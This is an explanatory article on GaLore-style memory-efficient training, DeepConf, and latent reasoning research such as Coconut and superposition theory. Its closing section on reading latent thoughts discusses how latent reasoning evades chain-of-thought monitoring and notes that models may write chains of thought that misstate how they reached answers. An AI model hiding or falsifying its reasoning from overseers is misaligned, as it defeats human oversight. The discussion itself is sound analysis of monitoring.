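where N is the number of training examples in a batch, and the matrices A, B and C depend on the data and the rest of the network. Suppose those matrices stay constant for a while and training uses plain gradient descent instead of Adam. Each step then multiplies every component of the gradient by 1 − ηλ, where λ is a constant that differs between components. After 100 steps, a component with ηλ = 0.1 has shrunk to 0.003% of its size, while one with ηλ = 0.01 still has 37%. The slowest components come to dominate, and the gradient's effective rank falls.

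The rank may not fall very far, though. The general bound is n/2, which for a 4,096-wide matrix is 2,048, twice the rank GaLore used. Transformers also aren't reversible networks, so the team adapted *JoMA*, a 2023 theory by Tian and others, to prove the result for one matrix in each layer's feed-forward part, assuming linear activations and a steady incoming gradient. They left attention for later. The convergence proof covers a simpler method than GaLore, with a fixed P and without Adam.

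Much of the mathematics came from Tian's earlier theory, but the method seems to have come from Zhao, who writes on a personal homepage of a doctorate at Caltech, "where I invented GaLore". Zhao had published on low-rank training in 2023 with Anima Anandkumar of Caltech, who advised the GaLore work equally with Tian.

### The experiments

The team trained LLaMA-style models from scratch on C4, a large collection of web text. The table gives perplexity (lower is better), with the estimated memory for weights and optimizer state in brackets.

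| Model size | Full Adam | GaLore | LoRA | ReLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 34.06 (0.36 GB) | 34.88 (0.24 GB) | 34.99 (0.36 GB) | 37.04 (0.36 GB) |
| 130 million | 25.08 (0.76 GB) | 25.36 (0.52 GB) | 33.92 (0.80 GB) | 29.37 (0.80 GB) |
| 350 million | 18.80 (2.06 GB) | 18.95 (1.22 GB) | 25.58 (1.76 GB) | 29.08 (1.76 GB) |
| 1 billion | 15.56 (7.80 GB) | 15.64 (4.38 GB) | 19.21 (6.17 GB) | 18.33 (6.17 GB) |

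It is not very surprising that GaLore beats LoRA and ReLoRA, because LoRA was designed for fine-tuning and ReLoRA ran without its usual warm-up. It is more impressive that GaLore comes so close to full Adam.

The team trained 7-billion-parameter models on 19.7 billion tokens to compare the 8-bit versions of both methods. GaLore was slightly ahead early in training but finished slightly behind, with a perplexity of 14.65 against 14.61. The team ran each method only once, without tuning.

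*GaLore* is best known for showing that a 7-billion-parameter model could be trained on one consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. In the team's measurements, training on one device took 22 GB with batches of up to 500 tokens, which would fit on an RTX 4090, but they used 64 A100 chips for the full training run. Training on one chip would also be slow. In a test on a 1-billion-parameter model, GaLore processed about 1,020 tokens a second on an A100. At that rate, 19.7 billion tokens would take over seven months, and a 7-billion-parameter model would be slower unless larger batches made up the difference.

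GaLore's advantage was smaller in fine-tuning. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, GaLore averaged 85.89 and LoRA averaged 85.61 at rank 4. The two were practically tied at rank 8.

### Objections and successors

The decomposition is slow. In *Q-GaLore*, Zhang, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) timed one round for a 7-billion-parameter model at about 10 minutes. With an update every 200 steps, the decompositions in a 150,000-step run would take about 125 hours. Zhao and colleagues had called the overhead negligible, at under 10%. Both can be right, since 125 hours adds little to months of training on a single card but a lot to days of training on a cluster.

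Zhang and colleagues noticed that in some layers P settles early in training. Q-GaLore therefore compares successive versions of P and doubles the interval between decompositions when they stay similar. On a 130-million-parameter model, it performed about as well as GaLore with 36% of the decompositions. It also stores P in 4 bits per number and the weights in 8. At that precision, ordinary rounding would erase small updates, so Q-GaLore rounds at random. An update worth a tenth of the smallest possible change has a one-in-ten chance of causing that change, which makes the updates correct on average.

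This cut the memory needed for a 7-billion-parameter model to about 15 GB, small enough for a 16 GB card. It also lowered quality somewhat, as the 1-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 16.25, compared with 15.64 for GaLore. According to a footnote, Tian was an adviser and all the experiments took place at the university.

*APOLLO* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the decomposition. The paper found that language models train about as well with one scaling factor per column as with Adam's separate step size for every weight. APOLLO projects the gradient with a random matrix and runs Adam on the small result only to estimate those factors. It then applies them to the full gradient, so it discards no directions. Combined with 8-bit weights, its smallest version trains a 7-billion-parameter model in under 12 GB. Zhenyu Zhang and Zhangyang Wang co-wrote both APOLLO and GaLore, but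 Tian did not co-write APOLLO.

*Subspace Optimization for Large Language Models with Convergence Guarantees* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024), from Peking University, raised a deeper objection with an example in which GaLore never reaches the solution. Training estimates the gradient from a small batch of text, so G is the true gradient plus noise. Close to a minimum, the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise stays. The decomposition picks the largest directions, which are now mostly noise, so P can miss the true gradient entirely. He, Li and colleagues proved that GaLore does converge if there is no noise, the noise is equal in all directions, or batches keep growing during training. Their remedy is to switch to random projections in the last phase, since a random P will sometimes catch the true gradient.

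*Fira* (2024) objects that GaLore loses whatever part of the gradient lies outside the current subspace. Fira scales that part and adds it back, although *Unbiased Gradient Low-Rank Projection* (2025) notes that this correction has no rigorous theoretical justification.

The best evidence on whether these problems matter in practice comes from *GaLore 2* (Su, Gu and colleagues, 2025). DiJia Su of FAIR led the project, with Zhao, Tian and two members of Meta's PyTorch team. They replaced the exact decomposition with a randomised one that was 15 times as fast and worked just as well, so the first objection is now much weaker. Purely random projections did much worse, which is compatible with He and colleagues' advice to use them only at the end.

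Su and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 billion tokens, 25 times as many as in the original paper, using 256 H100 chips. GaLore did worse than 8-bit Adam for the first 150 billion tokens, better from about 200 to 380 billion, and about the same by the end. The run showed no sign of the stall in He and colleagues' example, perhaps because training of large models usually ends well before the true gradient vanishes.

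The team also found that the two models had nearly identical average scores on standard benchmarks, but this is weak evidence that they are equally good. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, GaLore's model scored 25% and Adam's 26%, about what guessing would give. The loss curves are a better guide, because a test that neither model can do doesn't show whether one is worse.

### Use in large training runs

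Su and colleagues say that GaLore is widely used and that PyTorch and Hugging Face have integrated it. But Su and colleagues name no production model trained with it, and their own long training run was an experiment. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a paper on optimizers, still presents GaLore as a representative low-rank method. This shows that researchers know the method, but it doesn't show whether big laboratories train with it.

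Large laboratories probably need GaLore less because they already split the optimizer state across many chips. When Su and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter model on just two chips, GaLore used 72.8 GB per chip and Adam 77.6 GB, a saving of only 6%. Across 256 chips, Adam's averages for such a model take up about an eighth of a gigabyte per chip. *Unbiased Gradient Low-Rank Projection* describes a different optimizer, Muon, as gaining ground for large models, and one of the works it cites for this is from Yuxin Wu's company, which makes the Kimi models.

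### Low rank in reinforcement learning

Much of today's training is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and code. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how this training changes a model's weights. Hanqing Zhu, who had also led APOLLO, did the work as an intern at Meta. Tian was one of three equal advisers, and Zhao was a co-author.

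Reinforcement learning appeared to leave 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with at most 19% for supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). This is largely because the usual 16-bit number format is too coarse to record very small changes. Most of the gap disappeared when the team raised the learning rate.

The team took a low-rank approximation of each weight matrix and called its largest entries the principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than expected by chance. Of the variants tested, training made the least progress when the team updated only the principal weights. Updating only the other weights and the very small ones, about 70% of the total, closely matched a full run.

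A small rank seems to be enough for reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues cite a report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab that LoRA can match full training in this setting even at rank 1. But it is wrong to assume that the strongest directions in the existing weights are the ones to train. PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from those directions, gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA in tests on two small models, and often collapsed at higher learning rates.

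GaLore takes its directions from the gradient rather than the weights, so this result isn't direct evidence against it. The adapter experiments covered LoRA and PiSSA, so they don't settle the question for GaLore. The objection from He and colleagues may be a bigger concern, since gradients in reinforcement learning tend to be noisy.

### Jiawei Zhao and Deep Think with Confidence

Zhao joined FAIR as a research scientist after Caltech. *Q-GaLore*, from July 2024, still lists Zhao at Caltech, and *GaLore 2*, from April 2025, lists Zhao at FAIR. It is unclear whether Zhao stayed at Meta after its layoffs in October 2025. *The Path Not Taken*, from that November, lists Zhao at Meta, but it also lists Tian there, who was leaving or had already left.

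At FAIR, Zhao moved from making training more efficient to making reasoning more efficient. One way to get better answers from a model is to have it attempt a problem hundreds of times and take a majority vote, but this uses an enormous number of tokens. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used fewer tokens by dropping attempts in which the model seems unsure. Yichao Fu, an intern from the University of California, San Diego, and Zhao contributed equally, and Tian is a co-author.

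The method, DeepConf for short, measures confidence at each token from the probabilities P(j) of the k likeliest next tokens:

C = −(1/k) Σⱼ log P(j)

C is high when the model gives one token nearly all the probability, because the other tokens then have tiny probabilities. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. DeepConf averages C over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens, because an average over the whole attempt can hide a stretch where the reasoning broke down.

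The model first completes 16 attempts at each problem, which the program uses to set a threshold. Under the strict setting, only about the top tenth of these attempts would meet it. The program then stops any new attempt as soon as its window average falls below the threshold. It counts the answers from the remaining attempts as votes, giving more weight to confident ones, until one answer has 95% of the vote or the model has made 512 attempts.

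The DeepConf paper's two headline results, 99.9% accuracy on AIME 2025 (a school mathematics contest with 30 problems) and 84.7% fewer tokens, come from different experiments. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, DeepConf reached 99.9% by filtering 512 finished attempts, which saves no tokens. When it stopped attempts early, it used 84.7% fewer tokens and scored 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for an ordinary majority vote. Even the larger accuracy gain is less than one of the 30 problems.

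The gains were bigger where the model had more room to improve. On another contest, HMMT 2025, a small DeepSeek model rose from 69.8% to 77.6% with 64% fewer tokens. But gpt-oss-120b fell from 92.8% to 92.0% on the same contest, and filtering finished attempts by their last 2,048 tokens cut its score from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues attributed such losses to the model being confident in wrong answers, which filtering by confidence makes worse. By April 2026, another group was testing DeepConf. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) includes experiments on a half-billion-parameter model, with a 64-token window to suit much shorter solutions.

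## Latent reasoning: from search traces to Coconut

Language models usually solve hard problems better when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Each token passes once through a fixed number of layers, so a model that answers immediately has only that much computation to work with. When it writes down a step, that step becomes part of its input, and the next pass can build on it. But writing these steps takes extra computation, and *Rethinking LLM Reasoning* points out that the chain is often far longer than the answer, even for simple tasks.

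Deep Think with Confidence reduces this computation by stopping weak attempts early. Latent reasoning keeps the intermediate steps as vectors instead of writing them out as text. Quanta Magazine (2025) explained that a model already computes with vectors and has to leave that mathematical space whenever it produces words.

### Searchformer and Dualformer

Before Coconut, two projects at FAIR trained transformers to write out the steps of a search. In *Beyond A\** (2024), Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues used mazes and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A\* is a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route. It keeps a list of positions to examine and always picks the one with the lowest sum of distance so far and estimated distance to the goal. The team logged each position when A\* added it to the list and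 when it finished examining it, then appended the solution. They trained transformers to predict the whole record, including the dead ends.

The records made the training texts 10 to 100 times as long. Even so, models trained on them found optimal plans more often than larger models trained only on the solutions, and they needed a tenth as many examples.

To shorten the searches, the team then sampled many records from the trained model for each training puzzle, kept any that were shorter than the original and still ended in an optimal plan, and trained the model again on those. The resulting model, Searchformer, solved 93.7% of unseen Sokoban puzzles optimally, with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A* program it had learned from. Taking fewer steps doesn't make it a faster solver, because an ordinary program needs very little computation for each step, while Searchformer has to write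 several tokens.

DiJia Su, a co-author of Searchformer, led *Dualformer* (2024). Su's team randomly deleted parts of the search records used for training, so that one model learned to plan with or without writing out the search. Each search starts with the word "create" and each solution with the word "plan". Supplying "plan" as the first word makes the model give its solution directly, and supplying "create" makes it search first. With neither, whether the model searches first depends on the problem. The team also tried the idea on maths problems in ordinary language, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

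### How Coconut works

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, changed one step in the loop that produces text. Normally the model uses the top layer's hidden state h to pick a token x, and that token's vector e(x) becomes its next input. Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", skips the choice:

ordinary model: next input = e(x), with x picked using softmax(W·h)
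Coconut: next input = h

Here W is the matrix that scores every token. In GPT-2, the 2019 model that Hao's team used, h contains 768 numbers. Picking a token reduces them to one of about 50,000 options, while Coconut feeds all 768 into the next step.

A marker after the question switches the model to this latent mode, and a second marker switches it back after a fixed number of latent thoughts. The team also trained a classifier to determine when to stop, which worked about as well as using a fixed number.

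A model has to learn to use its own hidden states as input, and Hao and colleagues taught it in stages. Suppose the training data give a solution with three written steps:

1. Train on the question, all three steps and the answer, as usual.
2. Replace the first step with latent thoughts (one for logic problems, two for maths) and train the model to predict the second step, the third step and the answer.
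3. Replace the second step in the same way, then the third, until only latent thoughts stand between question and answer.

The training loss covers only the remaining text, so a latent thought doesn't have to encode the words it replaced as long as it helps predict what comes next. Because the thought is a vector rather than a choice between words, the error signal can flow back through it to earlier thoughts. But training is slow because each thought depends on the one before. Training with n latent thoughts takes n + 1 passes in sequence, while ordinary training processes all the written tokens in parallel.

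*Token Assorted* (2025), another paper by Su, Tian and others, is a compromise that replaces the early reasoning steps with codes from a learned list and leaves the later steps in words. A model can predict such a code like any other token, so training can stay parallel. But each code is still one choice from a fixed list, so it can't represent an arbitrary blend as a Coconut vector can.

### Results against written reasoning

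Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on two sets of logic puzzles. ProntoQA is the easier of the two. ProsQA, which the team made, gives interlinked statements such as "every dax is a wug" and asks which of two categories someone belongs to. Many of the statements are not needed for the answer. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of tokens generated, including latent thoughts, in brackets.

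| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| Answer at once | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Coconut without staged training | 14.4% (8.2) | 52.4% (9.0) | 76.1% (14.2) |
| Staged training, pause tokens for thoughts | 24.1% (2.2) | 100.0% (3.0) | 96.6% (8.2) |
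| Staged training, no thoughts | 21.6% (2.3) | 99.9% (3.0) | 95.5% (8.2) |

On GSM8K, Coconut scored almost nine points lower than written reasoning, though it used a third as many tokens. On ProsQA, it scored almost 20 points higher.

The last two rows, however, make the ProsQA result less impressive. A model trained in stages with pause tokens, which are identical placeholders that carry nothing over from the previous step, did almost as well as Coconut. So did a model trained in stages with nothing between question and answer. An earlier method by Yuntian Deng and colleagues, which gradually deletes the written steps without replacing them, scored 98.2%. Most of the gain on ProsQA therefore seems to come from the staged training. GSM8K is better evidence for latent thoughts, which beat pause tokens there by ten points.

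The written baseline was also at a disadvantage because its training examples showed only correct routes, with none of the backtracking from dead ends that appeared thousands of times in Searchformer's training data. The ProsQA comparison therefore pits latent reasoning against a model that hadn't been trained to search in writing, and one that had might have done much better.

### The theory of superposition

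Hao and colleagues also examined what the latent thoughts contain. They made the model switch back to words after one or two thoughts and measured how likely it was to name each category next. In one puzzle, the most likely category after one thought was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After two thoughts it was "rorpus", on a different branch, with a probability of 0.87. They concluded that the model was running something like a breadth-first search, which explores all branches level by level instead of following one to its end. This requires a single vector to represent several candidate steps at once, which is called superposition.

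Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that this can work. The first author is Hanlin Zhu of Berkeley, not the Hanqing Zhu who led APOLLO. The team studied reachability in directed graphs, which are sets of points joined by arrows. Given a starting point and two candidate points, the model must tell which candidate can be reached by following the arrows.

Take the arrows A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E, with A as the start and E and F as the candidates. A written chain has to name B or C first. If it picks B, it goes on to D and is stuck, so it must back up or guess. In Zhu's construction, the latent thoughts are

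after step 1: (A + B + C) / √3
after step 2: (A + B + C + D + E) / √5

where each letter stands for that point's vector. These vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so multiplying the second thought by E gives 1/√5, or about 0.45, and multiplying it by F gives 0. The model answers E, and never had to choose between B and C.

A two-layer transformer is enough. The first layer copies each arrow's two ends onto a single token. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every arrow that starts at a point it already contains, and adds the points where those arrows end. A final step removes noise and makes the weights equal again.

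This takes about D latent steps, where D is the graph's diameter, the longest distance between any two connected points. For written steps and a fixed number of layers, the best known result is on the order of n² steps, where n is the number of points. For a graph with 1,000 points and a diameter of 10, that means about ten latent steps or roughly a million written ones. But nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many, and Hanlin Zhu and colleagues leave the question open. To search in parallel, the construction also needs vectors wide enough to give every possible point its own direction.

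The team then trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA puzzles that take three or four steps. With Coconut, the model solved nearly all of them. With written reasoning, it solved about 75%, and a twelve-layer model solved 83%; guessing would solve 50%. The latent thoughts resembled those in the proof, but they gave more weight to the points reached most recently and still more weight to those on the correct route.

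The model's exploration was odd because its training examples showed only the correct route. It searched in much the same way when the team trained it on random points at the right distance instead. A proof that suitable weights exist also doesn't explain why training finds them, so a second paper by Zhu and others in 2025 analysed the training dynamics to explain how superposition emerges from Coconut's objective.

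### Do trained models use it?

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested this by simply removing the latent thoughts. They first trained Coconut on ProsQA the way Hao had, starting from models that already knew English:

| Model | Written chain | Coconut | Coconut, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 85.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
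| SmolLM2 (135 million) | 72.7% | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2 (360 million) | 85.0% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2 (1.7 billion) | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The thoughts made almost no difference. When the team decoded them, the final answer already dominated the first thought, and they saw no sign of intermediate steps. They concluded that the model finds the answer in a single pass over the question and then copies it through the thoughts. This fits Hao's result of 95.5% with no thoughts. The advantage over written reasoning also shrinks as model size increases, from 20.6 points in the smallest SmolLM2 model to 1.7 points in the largest.

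Models trained from scratch behaved differently. A two-layer model's score fell from 94.5% to 13.8% without its latent thoughts, which spread their weight over several possible next steps. Width mattered more than depth, as the theory would suggest. With about 15 million parameters each, a model with two wide layers reached 96.0%, while one with twelve narrow layers reached 72.4%. So the theory seems to describe models like the ones Zhu trained, but not the fine-tuned GPT-2 that inspired it.

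The method of measurement may partly explain why Hao saw a search in the fine-tuned model. Hao's team had the model continue in words at a point where it had learned in training to name an intermediate step. Rizvi-Martel's team instead decoded the vectors directly.

They also examined a much larger model, QwQ-32B, with Soft Thinking, a method that needs no extra training and feeds back an average of token vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Inside the model, this average was nearly identical to the single most likely token, with a similarity of 0.996 out of 1. The averages were already close to one token when they were fed in. But even when the team mixed tokens equally in another model, Pythia-1B, the last layers produced a narrow set of predictions. This tendency grew during the model's original training, apparently as a result of learning to predict the next word.

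This is strong evidence against superposition in fine-tuned Coconut on logic puzzles, but weaker evidence about latent reasoning in general. The removal test didn't cover GSM8K, where latent thoughts had helped most. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also left out latent reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, which they say Natasha Butt and colleagues used to match written reasoning on maths benchmarks. They suggest that vectors may be useful because they can express intermediate results that no word fits.

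### Larger models

Most experiments on Coconut still use small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) covers models up to Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters) and also examines a rival method, CODI. CODI trains a model to give the right answer and to match its hidden states, at certain steps, to those of a model that writes out its reasoning. This matching ties the latent steps more closely to a written solution than Coconut's training does.

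The biggest application of latent reasoning may be at OpenAI, using a different method from Coconut's. In September 2026, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", in which a model runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. Coconut instead runs all its layers once and adds the result to the sequence as a new input. By November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra among the top two public models. If the report is right, latent computation now works at the largest scale, but that doesn't validate Coconut or superposition.

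### Reading latent thoughts

A latent thought is a long list of numbers, so it is harder to check than a written chain of thought, which people can read. This is why the news about Astra worried safety researchers. Some of the content can be recovered. When Hao and colleagues decoded the first latent thought in a maths problem, they often found intermediate values from the calculation. In Zhu's graphs, every point has a known vector, so reading a thought takes one multiplication per point. Large models don't come with a similar list of known vectors for reading their thoughts.

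Written reasoning isn't fully trustworthy either, since a model may reach its answer differently from how it says it did. A blogger at iter.ca argues from this that latent reasoning could even be safer, given good tools for reading it, because many models can control what they write in their chains of thought, while a latent thought has no separate public version to falsify. The blogger still leans towards thinking latent reasoning is worse for safety.

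Tian expects latent reasoning to spread. *The Coming AI Flood*, pv-ai-ops' March 2026 summary of his views, describes future agents that work in vectors because words are too slow. In April, according to ICLR's *Panel Discussion* (2026), he joined Tom Goldstein, a co-author of a 2025 paper on recurrent depth, on a panel about the obstacles to reasoning in latent space.

In the June 2026 interview with Huxiu, mostly about Recursive Superintelligence, Tian said interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, was more important than before because of safety and cost. People who understand a model's internal mechanisms can judge what threats it may pose, and whether a self-improving system has crossed a line or merely found something new. Researchers who understood the model could also tell earlier whether a training run, which can take tens of thousands of chips, was going well.

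Latent reasoning makes this plan harder to carry out because it removes the part of a model's work that is easiest to inspect. The dispute over Coconut isn't encouraging, because two teams examined the same kind of model, with only 124 million parameters, and reached opposite conclusions about how it solves a logic puzzle.

### Su, Hao, Zhu and the senior co-authors

Shibo Hao, of the University of California, San Diego, worked on Coconut at Meta. Hao had led a 2023 paper on combining language models with explicit planning. Its last author, Zhiting Hu of the same university, also co-wrote Coconut. Tian had been working on Searchformer and Dualformer, so all three had an interest in search before this project. The Coconut paper doesn't credit anyone in particular with the idea of feeding the hidden state back into the model.

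Sainbayar Sukhbaatar of FAIR is the second author of Searchformer, Dualformer and Coconut, and links the three projects as much as Tian, who also worked on all of them. Jason Weston, also of FAIR, worked only on Coconut, as second-to-last author. *Beyond A\** lists Lehnert and Tian as contacts, which suggests that Tian had a leading part in that project.

Hanlin Zhu and Hao contributed equally to the superposition paper. Zhu's co-authors at Berkeley were Jiantao Jiao and Stuart Russell, whose textbook with Peter Norvig is Searchformer's reference for A*. The acknowledgements include a gift to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Zhu, Jiao and Russell also wrote a paper without Tian in 2025 on how models combine two facts, so Zhu's work on reasoning didn't depend on the link with Meta.

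In 2025 Zhu was still at Berkeley, and Hao's only listed affiliation was San Diego. Su was at FAIR from at least February 2024 to April 2025, when *GaLore 2* came out.
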